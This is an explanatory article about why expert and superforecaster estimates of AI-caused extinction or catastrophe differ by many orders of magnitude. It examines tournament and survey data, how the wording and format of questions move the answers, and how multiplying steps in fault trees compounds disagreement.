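# Why expert estimates of AI catastrophe differ by many orders of magnitude

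## What the estimates say and how far apart they are

For some years, AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or kill a large part of humanity. Estimates range from near certainty this century to less than one in a billion. Such an estimate is usually called "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) called the term suddenly mainstream. A couple of weeks earlier, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. When pressed for a figure in 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad settled on 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, for the years to 2070.

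Remarks like these illustrate the disagreement but cannot measure it, because Hubinger and Thorstad spoke five years apart, about different periods, and perhaps had different events in mind. Measuring the gap requires asking many people the same question, with the same definition, at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, did this in 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It also published the raw data, so anyone can compare the answers person by person.

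### Probability, odds and the logarithmic scale

Some probabilities are based on counting past events. An actuary who gives a house a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year can use records of fires, but there is no such record for human extinction. A forecaster who gives human extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100 is stating a degree of belief. That person is as confident of extinction as of drawing a red ball, blind, from a bag of 3 red balls and 97 white ones. Two people can study the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic error. The outcome would not settle who was right either, since a 3% event sometimes happens.

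The same estimate can be written as a percentage, as a chance in some number, or as odds. A 5% probability is 1 chance in 20. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p), so 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. For rare events, the probability and the odds are almost equal.

Very small percentages, such as 0.0001% and 0.00001%, are hard to compare at a glance. Researchers therefore plot such estimates on a logarithmic scale, where each step of one order of magnitude multiplies the probability by ten. Two estimates p and q, with p the larger, are log₁₀(p/q) orders of magnitude apart, so 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are three orders of magnitude apart.

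| Percentage | "1 in X" | Odds | Base-ten logarithm of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | −0.3 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | −1.3 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −2 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −6 |
| 0.000000001% | 1 in 100 billion | 1 to about 100 billion | −11 |

A logarithmic scale has no lower end, because there is always a smaller probability and zero can't be plotted. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal contrasts this with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows nothing about Tanzania still knows that it has fewer people than the largest countries and more than a microstate, which limits the guess to a range of about five orders of magnitude. Common sense doesn't set similar limits on a guess about the probability of extinction.

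At the top, by contrast, the scale stops at 100%. Moving from 50% to 99% covers less than a third of an order of magnitude in probability, but about two in odds, which rise from 1 to 1 to 99 to 1. A logarithmic plot of probabilities therefore makes convinced pessimists look closer together than they are and spreads the sceptics out. The question format also affects the answers. Members of the public gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100, but 1 in 30 million when the institute asked again in "1 in X" form and supplied examples of rare events.

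### The tournament of 2022

Before the XPT, the figures people quoted came mostly from single authors. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at 10% over roughly a century. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the institute, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group of people about all such risks together.

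They recruited superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are people whom Tetlock's earlier tournaments had identified as unusually accurate on questions a year or two ahead, such as foreign elections or the price of gold. The domain experts came from universities, companies and think tanks, and worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another of the institute's posts, by Rose Hadshar, swaps the two figures by mistake. Its own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, more than the 80 it counts in total.

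The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from every field. In the third stage they merged teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and in the fourth they showed each team what other teams had forecast. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Everyone received background material, including any earlier expert estimates. Karger says the organisers spent about six months on definitions, and that participants got about three pages on what an AI catastrophe meant.

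For short-range questions, the institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected payment when they report the probability they really hold. A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate participants, so their own estimates on the distant questions were unpaid. They separately guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and the institute rewarded good guesses. It also paid cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates voted most useful. The published long-range figures are mainly the unpaid estimates, so the payments can have improved them only indirectly.

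The main AI questions concerned two events. Extinction meant that AI reduces the human population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar gives the medians, the answers that half of each group exceeded:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
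| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.62 |
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.27 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.87 |

Whether the groups agree more about the near future or the far future depends on the measure, as the last two columns show. The ratio between their estimates is largest for 2030 and shrinks for later dates, while the gap in percentage points is negligible for 2030 and largest for 2100.

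The XPT forecasts are now dated, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A more recent panel of experts gave median probabilities for AI catastrophe of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The XPT is still useful for showing the pattern of disagreement, which barely changed over four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

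### The individual answers

The two medians differ much less than the individual answers within each group, which titotal examined in 2026. The AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a spread of ten orders of magnitude among people with the same profession and the same background material. The superforecasters' estimates for 2100 spanned about eleven orders of magnitude. The 29 AI experts who answered for 2100 differed less. Two gave estimates far below the rest, and the others' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

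Those ranges leave out the people who answered exactly zero. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, and it makes the ratio between the highest and lowest answers infinite. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 participants had given zero for AI extinction by 2100, six of them superforecasters. Grilo calls such answers unreasonable and excludes them from the averages, but supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". The 2026 plots show the zeros at 1 in a quadrillion so that they are visible. They are included in the medians there but not in the standard deviations, which slightly understates the spread. Neither treatment is wrong, but any figure for the total spread depends on how those seven answers are handled.

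Grilo's figures also reveal how few individuals stretch the range. Grilo pooled the two groups and expressed each answer as a yearly risk r, using r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78) for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. Turned back into probabilities for the whole period, the non-zero answers look like this:

| Position among the non-zero answers | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 100 billion |
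| 5th percentile | about 1 in a million |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

Five of the eleven orders of magnitude lie between the lowest answer and the 5th percentile, a range that contains about eight people's answers. Without those eight and the seven answers of zero, the spread would be roughly six orders of magnitude, which is still unusually wide even for questions about extinction. Grilo compared yearly risks and found that the 95th percentile was about 490,000 times the 5th for AI, about 5,800 times for nuclear war, and about 66,500 times for natural causes such as asteroids. Individual answers on natural causes were thus nearly five orders of magnitude apart, even though the medians of experts and superforecasters were virtually identical, at around 0.004%.

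The groups are also small, especially the expert group. About 500 people applied as experts, and research assistants screened them. The 80 who took part were divided among several fields, with about 30 in AI, 14 in nuclear weapons and 15 in existential risk in general. Participants argued online for four months, and one reader noted in the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. With 29 answers, one extreme answer can add several orders of magnitude to the range. The range also tends to grow with the number of people asked, so the superforecasters' range of eleven orders of magnitude for 2100 does not prove that they disagree more than the AI experts do.

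Karger calls the expert group a convenience sample, and selection may have biased the estimates in both directions. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they did not think the risks were real. According to the tournament's full report, quoted by another reader of the announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which extinction risk is a central concern. Recruiting differently might well have changed the medians, but it seems unlikely to have produced agreement, because people recruited the same way already differed this much.

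People disagree more, in orders of magnitude, about 2030 than about 2100, which is odd because the near future is easier to foresee. The groups' medians differ 200-fold for 2030 and 8-fold for 2100. The same pattern holds within the groups. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers covers more orders of magnitude for 2030 than for 2100, and the general existential-risk experts' answers stay within one or two orders of magnitude for 2100 but vary widely for 2030. Nobody has established the cause, but arithmetic probably explains a good part of it.

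AI can kill everyone by a given date only if a sufficiently capable AI exists by then. In 2022, the experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, so both groups thought an arrival by 2030 would be early, and people's estimates of early arrival vary widely. Suppose one forecaster gives capable AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, while another puts the chance of arrival at 1 in 10,000 and the chance that it then kills everyone at 1%. Their answers for 2030 are 0.5% and 1 in a million, a ratio of 5,000. Without changing their beliefs, they might put the chance of arrival by 2100 at 90% and 60%, which makes their answers for that date 9% and 0.6%, a ratio of 15.

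The lack of a lower limit on the scale adds to the spread. Someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is out of the question still has to enter a number, and whether they enter 1 in a million or 1 in 100 billion may depend on little more than an arbitrary choice of how many zeros to type.

### Which differences matter for a decision

Counting orders of magnitude gives every factor of ten equal weight, although for most purposes a tenfold increase matters far more when the probability is already high. Moving from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in a million crosses five orders of magnitude but raises the probability by only about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that adds about 8,000 expected deaths (the increase in probability times the number who would die). Moving from 5% to 50% is a single order of magnitude, but it raises the probability by 45 percentage points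 and adds 3.6 billion expected deaths.

Karger advised Rodriguez and Harris that the choice between ratios and percentage points depends on what the estimates are for. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by a loss, so a tenfold disagreement about the probability becomes a tenfold disagreement about the expected damage. But a government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe under 5% needs to know whether the risk is 2% or 12%.

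Even in a cost-benefit calculation, estimates that differ by orders of magnitude lead to different decisions only if the threshold for acting lies between them. Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk, and extinction would destroy something worth L. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of extinction, p, is above C/(f × L). Purely for illustration, let L be a million dollars for each living person, or $8 quadrillion. A billion-dollar research programme that removes a tenth of the risk is then worth funding if p is above about 1 in 800,000. A $10 trillion restriction that halves the risk is worth it only if p is above 0.25%. The superforecasters' median XPT estimate for extinction by 2050, 0.03%, is too low to justify that restriction, while the AI experts' median of 1.1% is more than high enough.

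Differences among tiny probabilities affect very few decisions, because a programme that removes a tenth of the risk would have to cost just $8 million for the threshold to be 1 in 100 million. Counting future generations in L would lower all these thresholds, perhaps by a lot, and refusing on principle to act on tiny probabilities would raise them.

By the same arithmetic, a 5% risk already justifies nearly any precaution, so the difference between 5% and 50% matters for deciding whether to build the technology at all. If success brings a gain G and disaster a loss L, going ahead makes sense only if the odds of disaster are below G/L. Someone who values the gain at a fifth of the loss should go ahead at a 5% risk, where the odds are 1 to 19, but stop well before the risk reaches 50%, where they are 1 to 1.

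Differences between estimates matter for action only above about one in a million, and the costliest decisions depend on where the estimate falls in the top three orders of magnitude, from 0.1% to near certainty. The estimates still differ widely when the very low answers are set aside. Half of the non-zero answers in Grilo's pooled data were above 1%, and the highest was 92%.

People who disagree this much about the probability of catastrophe can still make some of the same decisions. The institute asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the eightfold difference between their medians for 2100. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when the institute asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending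 money on such risks. Hadshar suggests that they had favoured AI earlier because they thought it was underfunded at the time, a judgement that depends on existing budgets as well as probabilities.

Other calculations are more sensitive to the choice of estimates. Rodriguez mentioned Matt Clancy's study of whether scientific progress does more good than harm once technological risks are counted. Its results changed greatly depending on whether Clancy used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. In such cases, Karger recommends running the calculation with both sets and, if the conclusion flips, treating it as uncertain.

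## How the wording of the question moves the answer

Published estimates differ partly because people answer different questions. Thorstad's estimate, for example, covered the years to 2070, while Hubinger's covered a single decade. People also report very different numbers for the same event depending on whether they fill in a percentage or a "1 in X" chance. In the XPT, the AI experts' answers about extinction by 2030 spanned ten orders of magnitude. Everyone there answered the same questions, so differences between questions can't explain that spread, but the form of the answer might explain some of it.

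### Events, dates and assumptions

Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2024 interview that his team had found definitions in earlier estimates ranging from people being annoyed about AI to AI causing human extinction. Anyone comparing two estimates has to check how much harm each one requires, by what date, what the forecaster assumed about AI progress, and when a disaster counts as caused by AI.

The amount of harm specified in the question greatly affects the estimate. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a set of risk questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom it has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of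 2050. For an AI catastrophe, defined as over 800 million deaths within five years, the median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The higher threshold makes the probability between 12 and 62 times smaller.

Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% probability, higher than the experts did, although they had been far less worried than the experts about extinction in the XPT. Someone can therefore think that AI will very probably do serious harm and still have a low P(doom). Some LEAP forecasters said they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any single one could kill a tenth of humanity. Asking about extinction instead of catastrophe changes the estimates less. For 2100, the XPT's AI experts thought catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was five to six times as likely.

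The LEAP questions also show what happens when forecasters have to assume a particular future. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities of AI catastrophe were:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
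| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 0.7 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 0.7 |

The institute reports a roughly fivefold increase in risk from the slow scenario to the rapid one, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, perhaps because an AI that is still only an assistant in 2030 could hardly have killed 800 million people by then. The date can matter even more than the scenario, since the probability rises 25-fold between 2030 and 2100 in the slow scenario, though only tenfold in the rapid one. These figures are all medians, so they don't show how much individual experts disagree when they assume the same scenario.

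People who give a P(doom) in conversation rarely state their assumptions. One person may take it for granted that companies will build AI that surpasses humans, while another includes the chance that they fail. The XPT's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of AI extinction by 2100 when they were told to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

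The XPT medians give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement wording could explain. The AI experts' lowest median was 0.02%, for extinction by 2030, and their highest was 12%, for catastrophe by 2100. Two experts with identical views could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of 600, nearly three orders of magnitude, because they had those different events and dates in mind. The superforecasters' medians for the same two questions differ by more than four orders of magnitude. Most of the difference comes from the date. Among estimates for the whole century, the choice between extinction and catastrophe changes the result by a factor of four to six, and the choice between slow and rapid progress changes it by another factor of five, for a combined effect of a little under one and a half orders of magnitude.

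Correcting for such differences can also push estimates further apart. Hubinger gave the higher figure for the shorter period, so adjusting the two men's estimates to cover the same period would widen the gap. Nor would the correction reduce disagreement within the XPT, because all its participants were given the same definitions.

A shared definition still leaves some room for interpretation, especially about which catastrophes count as caused by AI. In LEAP, forecasters who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others treated nuclear war or a pandemic as a separate danger. But counting more catastrophes as AI's doing can't raise the answers much. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and an AI catastrophe at 10%, so attributing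 every catastrophe to AI would raise the second figure only to about 15%. Counting only catastrophes that an AI caused on its own initiative could lower an answer by much more.

Asking about a longer period and a wider range of outcomes can make a disagreement almost disappear. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%, a ratio of 167. The institute also asked them about the next 1,000 years and a wider group of bad outcomes, which included extinction and cases in which AI cut the human population by at least half and greatly reduced human wellbeing. Karger told Rodriguez that the worried participants then gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The institute changed the outcome and the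 period together, so the answers don't show how much each change contributed. Karger concludes that the groups differ strongly about when disaster might come, and the sceptics clearly didn't think it was close to impossible.

### Small changes of wording among AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has tested smaller changes of wording on far more people. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. According to its *FAQ*, each respondent received one of three questions at random, all about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Random assignment means the groups should hold the same views on average, so any sizeable difference between their answers comes from the wording.

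| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5%, the same medians as in the 2022 survey. The more specific wording probably makes the disaster easier to picture. The doubling of the median overstates the effect, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by about a fifth.

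Adding a 100-year limit to the question made little difference to the researchers' answers. Either they expected most of the danger to fall within that period, or they paid little attention to the limit.

AI Impacts also asked every respondent a question in another format. It told them to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example of an extremely bad outcome. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

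Requiring answers to add up to 100% prevents contradictions, such as giving a 60% chance to each of two mutually exclusive outcomes, but it also makes the answer depend on how many outcomes are listed. A respondent without firm views may start from an even split, which is 20% each for five outcomes and 10% each for ten, and adjust from there. In this survey the mean was lower than for the direct questions, so any pull towards 20% was not the strongest influence. A respondent who felt uneasy about AI could also express some of that unease by assigning probability to the milder category "bad", which the direct questions did not offer.

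The phrase about disempowerment also makes the answers ambiguous. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes that she can't tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. Reporting the figure as a 5% risk of extinction therefore goes beyond what the researchers answered, by an amount nobody has measured.

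Other researchers put the AI Impacts question to the audience of a public event at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The organisers had added "unimpeded" in brackets to the question, which suggests a future in which nobody steps in to stop AI development. They also let people choose among ranges instead of typing a number, and a middle range is a natural choice for people who don't know. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. The study lists all of these as likely reasons for the tenfold difference, but its design can't separate their effects.

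AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Some newer evidence on researchers' attitudes does not include a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, a view people could hold whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

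### Percentages and "1 in X"

Changing the answer format had a much larger effect, at least on members of the public. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates and asked them for probabilities in percent. It then went back to the same group with examples of events whose probability is known. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the participants had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The medians for extinction by 2100 were:

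| Cause of extinction | In percent | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 5.9 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 5.8 |

Later accounts sometimes mix up the two rows. For instance, titotal compares the 5% for extinction from any cause with the 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and gets a factor of 1.5 million. The correct ratios are about half that or less, but each is still close to six orders of magnitude.

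One thing barely changed between the two rounds. In percent, the median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes, and in the "1 in X" answers it was half. The participants seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, and almost no idea of how probable any of it is. (The medians may come from different people, so the comparison is rough.)

titotal's explanation is anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to stay close to a number that people have just seen or thought of. In a well-known experiment, participants gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after they had seen a roulette wheel stop at a high number. A "1 in X" question brings lotteries to mind, and the examples of lightning and presidents strengthen the effect. Percentages can pull the other way, because people mostly meet them between 1% and 100%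 and rarely see anything like 0.00001%. On this account neither format shows what people really believe. They may have had no particular number in mind before the question arrived. titotal adds that at least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and perhaps both are.

Karger gave Rodriguez an example of how little a percentage can convey. A *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and when asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Khan offered this as an optimistic estimate, but it is five times the XPT AI experts' median for extinction by 2100.

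*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting risks, advises against comparing chances in the "1 in X" format, because readers may take the larger number for the larger risk and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. If some participants in the institute's survey made this mistake, which nobody has shown, they would have typed a large X to express a large risk and so lowered the median.

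The institute's survey can't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, because the second round introduced both at once. Some participants may also have taken being asked again as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Separating these influences would take at least four randomly chosen groups, to test percentages and "1 in X" each with and without examples. In an online discussion of the results, one reader proposed pairing percentages with very rare events, and "1 in X" with common ones such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6).

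A later test suggests that the examples have some effect of their own. The institute kept the examples but removed the least likely ones, and several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. According to Karger, these people may be badly calibrated, or they may just want to say that the risk is very low and use whatever number on the list expresses that.

Examples can also give people information they lack. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. She could reason from lightning to stings because both kill a few people every year, but people can't learn much about AI from examples involving lightning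 or presidents.

### Whether experts are affected

If the format of a question affects experts' answers as much as it affects the public's, the AI experts' median of 3% in the previous section could have been one in several million in another format. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity in the same online discussion, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed a view on the subject and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than the average graduate. A critic agreed that the effect would shrink, but noted that the employee would be right even if it fell from six orders of magnitude to three for superforecasters and four for experts.

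AI Impacts defends its 5% median against a related suspicion, that researchers enter a small whole number when they mean something far smaller. Grace argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be rounded versions of tiny probabilities. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with those fractions would not change the median.

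This is a good reply to the charge of rounding, but it is less convincing against anchoring, because a person who has no number in mind isn't rounding anything. Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI's effects would give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. They give similar or somewhat higher numbers, but people who worry about AI are also likely to think about it more, which could hide a downward effect. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. As AI Impacts points out, this shows that worried respondents did not inflate the result. But it also fits the suspicion that people write 5% when they consider something unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

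Rounding limits how much disagreement a survey can reveal. If all answers are whole percentages from 1% to 99%, no two can be more than two orders of magnitude apart. The XPT shows much more disagreement than typical surveys, perhaps partly because its participants typed answers with many zeros after the decimal point. A comment on the institute's research plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests that even these answers may be too high. People rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they are more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse.

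Thinking in odds rather than percentages could have contributed to the spread of XPT forecasts, even though everyone filled in the same form. A forecaster who thinks in lottery odds and converts the result to a percentage might enter 0.00001%, while another with much the same view of AI who thinks in percentages might enter 1%. The public survey shows that a gap this large can arise without any disagreement about AI. It is unknown whether this happened among the experts, and the effect is unlikely to explain the differences among estimates from 1% to 50%, where both formats use familiar numbers.

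### A share reported as a probability

Researchers can also misreport the question they asked. An early LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid AI progress scenario. But the institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best match. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mistake, and titotal analysed its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

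Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 11 to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. (titotal's text has 13 at one point, but the published results follow from 11.) Her best prediction under the scoring rule in use, which penalises the square of the error, is the weighted average:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 panellists, or 35%.

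So an expert who believes 23% should answer 35%. If the scoring rule penalised errors in proportion to their size, she should answer about 20% (11 panellists), because that is the more likely of the two outcomes. A question about the chance that most panellists choose "rapid" would have a different correct answer again.

titotal doubts that many panellists did any such arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said that he had misread it. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute can't score a direct forecast of rapid progress, but it can count the panel's votes. He also said that the mistake had no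 large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points, and recommended asking for the direct probability as well, alongside questions that the institute can score.

The correction changes the result of combining the figure with the LEAP risk estimates. Under titotal's assumptions about the panel, an expert who predicts that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" thinks rapid progress has only about a 6% chance of happening. If the risk of catastrophe by 2100 in a rapid world is 10%, as the later panel estimated, the rapid scenario adds about 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. It would add 2.3 points if the 23% were treated as the probability of rapid progress. The right figure depends on how many panellists misread the question, which nobody knows.

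## How fault trees multiply disagreement

People who agree on the question and the answer's format can still reach very different estimates if they build them from several uncertain steps. For AI to kill most of humanity, for example, companies would have to build a sufficiently capable system, it would have to act against human interests, and people would have to fail to stop it. When forecasters multiply the probabilities of such steps, their disagreements about each step multiply too. Engineers have used fault trees for such calculations for decades and have tested how closely different analysts agree.

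### AND gates and OR gates

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure into the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), Bell Labs devised the method in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The analyst writes the failure at the top and works backwards, asking what could cause each event. Junctions called gates connect the events. At an AND gate, all the events below must happen for the one above to happen, while at an OR gate any one of them is enough.

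Take a hospital that loses all its power at some point in a year. This happens if the grid fails AND the backup generator doesn't run. The generator doesn't run if its engine won't start OR its fuel tank is empty. Suppose the chance of a grid failure during the year is 20%, the chance that the engine won't start is 2%, and the chance of an empty tank is 1%. For the OR gate, the analyst works out the probability that neither fault is present and subtracts it from 1:

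1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298.

For the AND gate, the analyst multiplies:

0.2 × 0.0298 ≈ 0.006, or about 1 in 170.

Both steps treat the events as independent. If the flood that cuts off the grid also disables the generator, 0.0298 is far too low, and the analyst needs the probability that the generator fails given that the grid has failed.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed published estimates of existential risk and found fault trees for both nuclear war and AI. They also found simpler models, equivalent to a single AND gate, that multiply the conditional probabilities along a chain of events, each a possible consequence of the one before.

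### Why small disagreements become large

Suppose a disaster requires six steps. One analyst gives each step a probability of 0.7, and another gives each 0.1. They differ by a factor of seven per step, and neither number looks extreme. But multiplying the six probabilities gives the first analyst a total of about 12% and the second one in a million, a difference of nearly 118,000 times, or about five orders of magnitude.

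The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₆.

The gap between two analysts' final estimates, in orders of magnitude, is the sum of their gaps on the individual steps. If one analyst's estimate is seven times the other's (0.85 orders of magnitude higher) on each of six steps, their final estimates differ by 5.1 orders of magnitude.

Here the second analyst is more sceptical about every step, so all the gaps add up. If that analyst were higher on some steps and lower on others, with no pattern, the gaps would partly cancel. When errors are independent, their variances add, so n steps with a standard deviation of s each have a combined variance of ns² and a combined standard deviation of s√n. A consistent leaning grows with n itself. If the typical error on one step is a factor of three, the typical error in the product is:

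| Number of steps | Independent errors | Consistent leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 |
| 9 | 27 | about 20,000 |
| 16 | 81 | about 43 million |

For the same reason, Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying the ends of uncertainty ranges. An analyst who is 90% sure that each of six probabilities lies between 0.1 and 0.7 might report a range from one in a million to 12% for the product. But the product is one in a million only if all six are at the bottom of their ranges at once. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is only about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 270.

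This arithmetic gives a rough idea of what could produce the spread in the XPT, where the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2030 covered ten orders of magnitude. In a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of about 30 answers typically lie four standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude. If the typical error is a factor of three per step, it would take more than 25 steps to spread people that widely with independent errors, but only about five if each person erred in the same direction at every step. Hardly anyone reasons through 25 steps, so if multiplication explains much of the spread, either each forecaster leans consistently high or low on most steps, or forecasters disagree about single steps by much more than a factor of three.

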